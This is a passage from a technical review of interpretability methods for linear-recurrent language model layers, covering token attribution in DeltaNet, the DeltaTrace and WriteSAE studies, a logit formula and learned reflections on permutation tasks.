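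Expanding the product over all the keys in between gives an exponential number of terms, but one can compute the weight without expanding it. The computation starts with $p = q_t$ and goes backwards through the text. At each token $s$, the weight is $\beta_s\,(k_s^\top p)$, and the computation then replaces $p$ with $p - \beta_s (k_s^\top p)\,k_s$. Each key therefore removes part of the query, and what is left determines the weights of older tokens. One pass over the text gives the weights of all earlier tokens for one query.

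If the two tokens from the start of this section both have write strength 1 and the query is $(1,0)$, the newer token has weight 0.707. Removing the query's component along the newer token's key leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, so the older token, with key $(0,1)$, has weight $-0.5$. The head therefore subtracts half of the older token's value, even though the original query is perpendicular to that token's key. This happens because the newer token's correction removed part of the older value at an overlapping key, and the query reads that correction. Without the newer token, the older one would have weight 0. The table lists the weight $-0.5$ but does not show which intervening token produced it. In Mamba, intervening tokens can shrink a mode's contribution but cannot create one or reverse its sign.

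The weights also apply only when all keys, gates and step sizes are fixed, so they give the effect of changing a token's value alone. Replacing a word in the text also changes its key and write strength. In DeltaNet, this changes the token's transition and therefore the weights of all earlier tokens.

### Dividing a change in the output among tokens

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of fixed coefficients by comparing two complete runs of the model. One run uses the original prompt, and the other replaces each prompt token under study with an end-of-sequence token. Both runs score the same stored response, and the method divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. A positive share means the token supports the response, and a negative share means it opposes it.

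Ordinary gradients don't add up to the right total, because they are accurate only for very small changes. Suppose a layer multiplies $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 in the masked run and are 3 and 2 in the original run. The product changes by 5, but the gradient at the original values gives $2 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 1 = 7$. Liang and colleagues instead use the averages of the two runs as slopes, which gives $1.5 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 = 5$, and they derive similar rules for the other operations. Since every rule preserves the total, the shares of all tokens add up exactly to the measured difference.

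A Gated DeltaNet update contains several such products. The layer decays the state, looks up the value stored at the key, subtracts it from the new value, scales the difference by the write strength, writes the result at the key and reads the state with the query. The method expresses the change in each step in terms of the changes in its inputs, taking one factor from the original run and the other from the masked run. It then swaps the runs, repeats the calculation and averages the two results. Working backwards through the text, it assigns shares of credit to the keys, queries and gates as well as the values, so an intervening token that altered an old entry receives credit for the alteration.

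The tests on a model with Gated DeltaNet used Qwen3.5-9B and 1,243 examples across 13 tasks. They compared DeltaTrace only with FlashTrace, which follows importance backwards through a long response. One measure was how quickly the response's score falls as the highest-ranked tokens are masked step by step. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of the 13 tasks by this measure, and on 12 by a variant that also takes into account the size of the attributions. It did worse on all three tasks in which several keys are requested at once by the first measure, but only on the one with eight keys by the variant. On every task with annotated evidence, DeltaTrace recovered more of that evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, it found all the supporting facts in 96 per cent of the examples, compared with 58 per cent for FlashTrace.

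Token-dependent eigenvectors did not visibly make this kind of attribution worse. On six tasks that required finding items in a long text, DeltaTrace recovered an average of 52 per cent of the evidence for Qwen3.5-9B and 48 per cent for Qwen3-8B, which has only attention layers. But the two models differ in their training, and a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers use full attention. The published results do not separate the layer types, so the attention layers may do most of the retrieval.

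The method shows which words in the prompt mattered but not what the state contained in between. How it divides the total into shares is also partly a convention, because two factors that change together have no unique individual effects. Averaging over the two orders in which the factors can be changed is reasonable, but other choices would preserve the same total.

### Replacing single writes with learned ones

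A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of patterns, called atoms, and reconstructs each activation of a network as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that single atoms correspond to features that people can name. Atoms for transformers are usually vectors, but *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses rank-one matrices, which have the same form as a write to the state. We write an atom as $f_i g_i^\top$, where $f_i$ is its key side and $g_i$ is its value side. With 128-dimensional keys and values, an atom has 256 parameters, while an unrestricted matrix has 16,384.

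Young trained such dictionaries on states that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with Gated DeltaNet layers, produced on 5,000 web texts. Each dictionary has 2,048 atoms, of which at most 32 are active at a time. Restricting the atoms to rank one raised the reconstruction error by at most 8 per cent in layers 1 and 9, but by 75 per cent in layer 17. In the layer 9 head that Young studied most, only 316 atoms were ever active on held-out text. Of these, 222 clearly resembled the model's own write at the tokens where they were active, and Young calls them registers. The other 94, called bundles, did not resemble any single write.

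Some atoms have recognizable triggers. One is active at punctuation next to list numbers, another on pieces of a newly introduced proper name, and a third on continuations of factual statements. Young could therefore describe some of what the layer writes even though its transitions do not commute, whereas no one seems to have published comparable descriptions for single modes of Mamba. However, a label for a particular atom holds only for one dictionary. When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start, fewer than 1 per cent of the atoms had a close match, although the number of registers and bundles stayed roughly the same.

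The main experiment tests whether an atom can replace a real write. At a token where atom $i$ is the strongest, Young removes the model's write $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$, inserts the atom scaled by its coefficient, and lets the model continue. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the change, which is zero if the probabilities are identical. As controls, Young deletes the write without replacing it or inserts a random rank-one matrix instead.

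The atom changed the output less than deletion did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, drawn from one head in each of three layers. The result doesn't depend on picking a favourable head, since the average over the 15 active heads of layer 9 was 89.3 per cent. But doing better than deletion is a weak test, and the atom still often changed the model's prediction. For a typical register atom, the replacement changed the most likely next token 42 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for deletion. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with the random matrix.

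The size of these effects is uncertain. Deleting every write at which a register was active raised the model's loss on 20 passages by only 0.005 bits per token, which is hard to reconcile with a median divergence of about 1 for deleting a single write. The share of positions where the atom wins is more reliable evidence than the divergences.

Young repeated the test on other models and in some cases tested a formula for an atom's effect on the output. The next part examines this formula. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the formula explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if they are worse than always guessing the average.

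| Model | Do transitions commute? | Atom beats deletion | $R^2$ of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | no | 92.4% | 0.98 |
| Gated DeltaNet (Qwen3.5-4B) | no | 48% | −0.05 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | no | 48.3% | not reported |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | no | 45.3% | not reported |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | yes | 88.1% | −0.07 |

An atom no better than deletion would win about half the time, so replacement fails in three of the four models whose transitions do not commute and succeeds in the one whose transitions do. This is weak evidence that non-commuting transitions are harder to interpret, because the two Qwen models have the same type of layer, yet replacement works in one and fails in the other. The larger model's dictionary even had a lower reconstruction error. Young concludes that atoms that are good for reconstructing a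 whole state need not match individual writes, since they aren't trained to.

DeltaNet's failure has a separate explanation. Its few register atoms matched the model's writes almost perfectly, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997, but 98 per cent of the state's squared size lay along a single rank-one direction. Young attributes this to the layer having no gate to make the state decay, so the state reflects the accumulated history much more than the latest write. Deleting a write changed the output by a median divergence of 0.00023, so the atoms had almost no room to improve on that result.

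Young expected the rank of a layer's write to determine how well atoms match it, and classified Mamba-2's write as diagonal. Across a head, however, that write is the outer product of $B_t$ and the inputs of the channels, so it also has rank one. Similarity to the write doesn't predict success, since Mamba-2's atoms resembled the model's writes least (with a median cosine of 0.06 for registers) but still worked as replacements. In Gated DeltaNet, the rank-one design made almost no difference. When Young trained an ordinary dictionary of unrestricted atoms and kept only the strongest rank-one part of its reconstruction, the success rate was 91.4 per cent, compared with 91.3 for the rank-one design.

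### What the logit formula leaves out

Young's formula predicts how a small addition to the state changes the logit of a word, which is the score that the model turns into a probability. For Gated DeltaNet, the part inside the layer has an exact solution. Add $\varepsilon f g^\top$ to the state at token $s$. The later writes are the same with and without the addition, so they cancel, and at token $t$ the difference between the two states is $\varepsilon\,G\,(Rf)\,g^\top$. Here $G = \alpha_t \cdots \alpha_{s+1}$ is the product of the gates and $R$ the ordered product of the rank-one factors $I - \beta k k^\top$, as in the earlier split of Gated DeltaNet's transitions. The query then changes the head's output by $\varepsilon\,G\,(q_t^\top R f)\,g$. Young's formula for the change in a word's logit is

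$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, G\,\big(q_t^\top f\big)\big(g^\top u\big),$$

where $u$ is the word's output vector, expressed in the coordinates of the head's values. (Young's equations switch between a state and its transpose. The version here matches the query with the key side of the atom, as the layer does.)

The formula simplifies by replacing $R$ with the identity, which removes everything that does not commute, and by treating the path from the head through all later layers as multiplication by a single number.

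Dropping $R$ is exact if $f$ is perpendicular to every later key, because then $Rf = f$. If one later key $k$ overlaps with $f$, the error in $q_t^\top f$ is $\beta\,(q_t^\top k)(k^\top f)$, which is small when either overlap is small. But small overlaps accumulate over a long text. Suppose later keys are independent, uniformly random unit vectors in 128 dimensions, and every write strength is 0.5. A typical key then has an inner product of about 0.09 with $f$. On average, $Rf$ equals $f$ multiplied by $(1 - 0.5/128)^n$ after $n$ tokens, which is 0.68 after 100 tokens and 0.02 after 1,000.

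At the main head in layer 9, the formula reaches a median $R^2$ of 0.98, which Young takes as evidence that the rank-one factors matter little there. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young estimated $G$ by least squares, with one number for each combination of prompt, atom and word, rather than computing it from the gates alone. This fitted number can absorb any overall shrinkage that $R$ causes and the effect of later layers, so the high $R^2$ doesn't show that $R$ is close to the identity. The keys and write strengths, which the model computes anyway, would allow a direct check, but Young does not report one. The formula also fits well only for the most likely words, with an $R^2$ of about 0.98 for the words ranked second to fifth and 0.05 for the word ranked fiftieth.

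Using the formula to choose new writes is a harder test. Young computed the value direction that should raise a target word's logit most and added it to the state at one token. The logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6 per cent of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and actual size of the change was only 0.16.

Larger edits had clearer effects. Young wrote such a direction at three consecutive tokens, making each write three times as large as the model's own. Target words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all of the 20-token continuations, up from a third. These 300 trials combine 30 prompts and five positions, so they can cover only about two target words. The same edit never succeeded for words with a much lower initial rank.

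The negative $R^2$ on Mamba-2 shows that non-commuting transitions cannot explain every failure. Mamba-2's transition is a single number times the identity, so its $R$ is exactly the identity and leaving it out introduces no error. Mamba-2 also has a multiplicative gate, which it computes in essentially the same way as Qwen3.5, as the exponential of a negative learned number times a softplus. Young's suggestion that a layer without the same gate needs a different formula for $G$ is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. More likely causes are the path through the later layers or the atoms, which had a different form for Mamba-2. On the larger Qwen model, the cause could be either overlap with later keys or a mismatch between the atoms and the writes.

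### Learned reflections in a model trained on permutations

No theory predicts which keys a layer should learn in ordinary language models, but tasks with a known mathematical structure make such predictions possible. For example, Siems and colleagues trained a DeltaProduct layer with two keys per token on permutations of four objects. Such a permutation can require three swaps, so a layer that represents each swap as one reflection would need three reflections per token. The trained layer needed only two, and geometry suggests an explanation.

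Each of a cube's 24 rotations permutes its four diagonals in a different way, so the rotations correspond one-to-one with the 24 permutations of four objects. Swapping two objects, for example, corresponds to a half-turn about an axis through the midpoints of two opposite edges. Every rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections, so a layer that uses this correspondence needs only two keys per token. Its write strengths should then be 2, and all its keys should lie in a three-dimensional subspace.

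The head described earlier, with write strengths close to 2 and nearly three-dimensional keys, fits both predictions. It is the only one of the layer's 12 heads that uses both factors as reflections. The keys and write strengths depend directly on the token, so Siems and colleagues could read the mechanism from them without decoding the state. In this case, token-dependent eigenvectors made the layer easier to interpret, because the key is the direction that the token reflects.

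The evidence does not confirm the whole mechanism. Two reflections rotate the state by twice the angle between their keys, and a cube's rotations other than the identity turn the cube by 90, 120 or 180 degrees. The two keys of a token should therefore be 45, 60 or 90 degrees apart, depending on the permutation. Siems and colleagues do not report these angles, or whether tracking fails when the head is disabled. Two reflections per token were also enough for the even permutations of five objects, which correspond in the same way to the rotations of a dodecahedron, but the published analysis covers only four objects.

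Such agreement is also easier to find in a model that has learned only one task. A head in a language model may track several things at once. If its write strengths cannot exceed 1, as in Qwen3.5, it also cannot produce reflections.

### Probing, patching and matched models

Probing and patching, two standard interpretability tools, have seen little use on these states. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Apart from Young's replacement tests, a limited search found no study from 2026 that probes or patches the recurrent states of Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Linear or RWKV-7. Peng and colleagues measured the size and stable rank of RWKV-7's states, but these measurements do not show what any part of a state represents.

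Neither state patching nor linear probing strictly requires a fixed eigenbasis. Patching a head's whole state works in any recurrent layer and can show which head holds a piece of information and at which token, but not which part of the state holds it. A linear probe is more sensitive to the transitions because it gives each entry of the state a fixed weight. If later keys change an entry, a probe trained on states just after a word may fail 50 tokens later. In DeltaNet, correcting the probe would again require all the keys in between. Probing only for a value direction would avoid part of the problem, since the transitions leave values unchanged, but it would still miss content that later tokens have erased.

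The same limited search found no study that isolates how non-commuting transitions affect interpretability. Such a study would have to apply the same method to models that differ only in whether their transitions commute. Young's comparison across architectures does not meet this condition, because the models also differ in size, training data and number of layers, and their dictionaries use atoms of different forms.

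Suitable pairs of models exist. *Gated DeltaNet-2* compares its full layer with a control that lacks the delta rule's correction but has the same state size, number of parameters and training recipe. The control's transitions only decay each coordinate separately, so they commute. The correction raised accuracy on three tests of finding hidden items in a long text by 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 percentage points. The paper also compares hybrid models that differ only in whether their recurrent layers are Mamba-2, KDA or Gated DeltaNet-2. These comparisons measured the models' performance, but not how well anyone can interpret their states.
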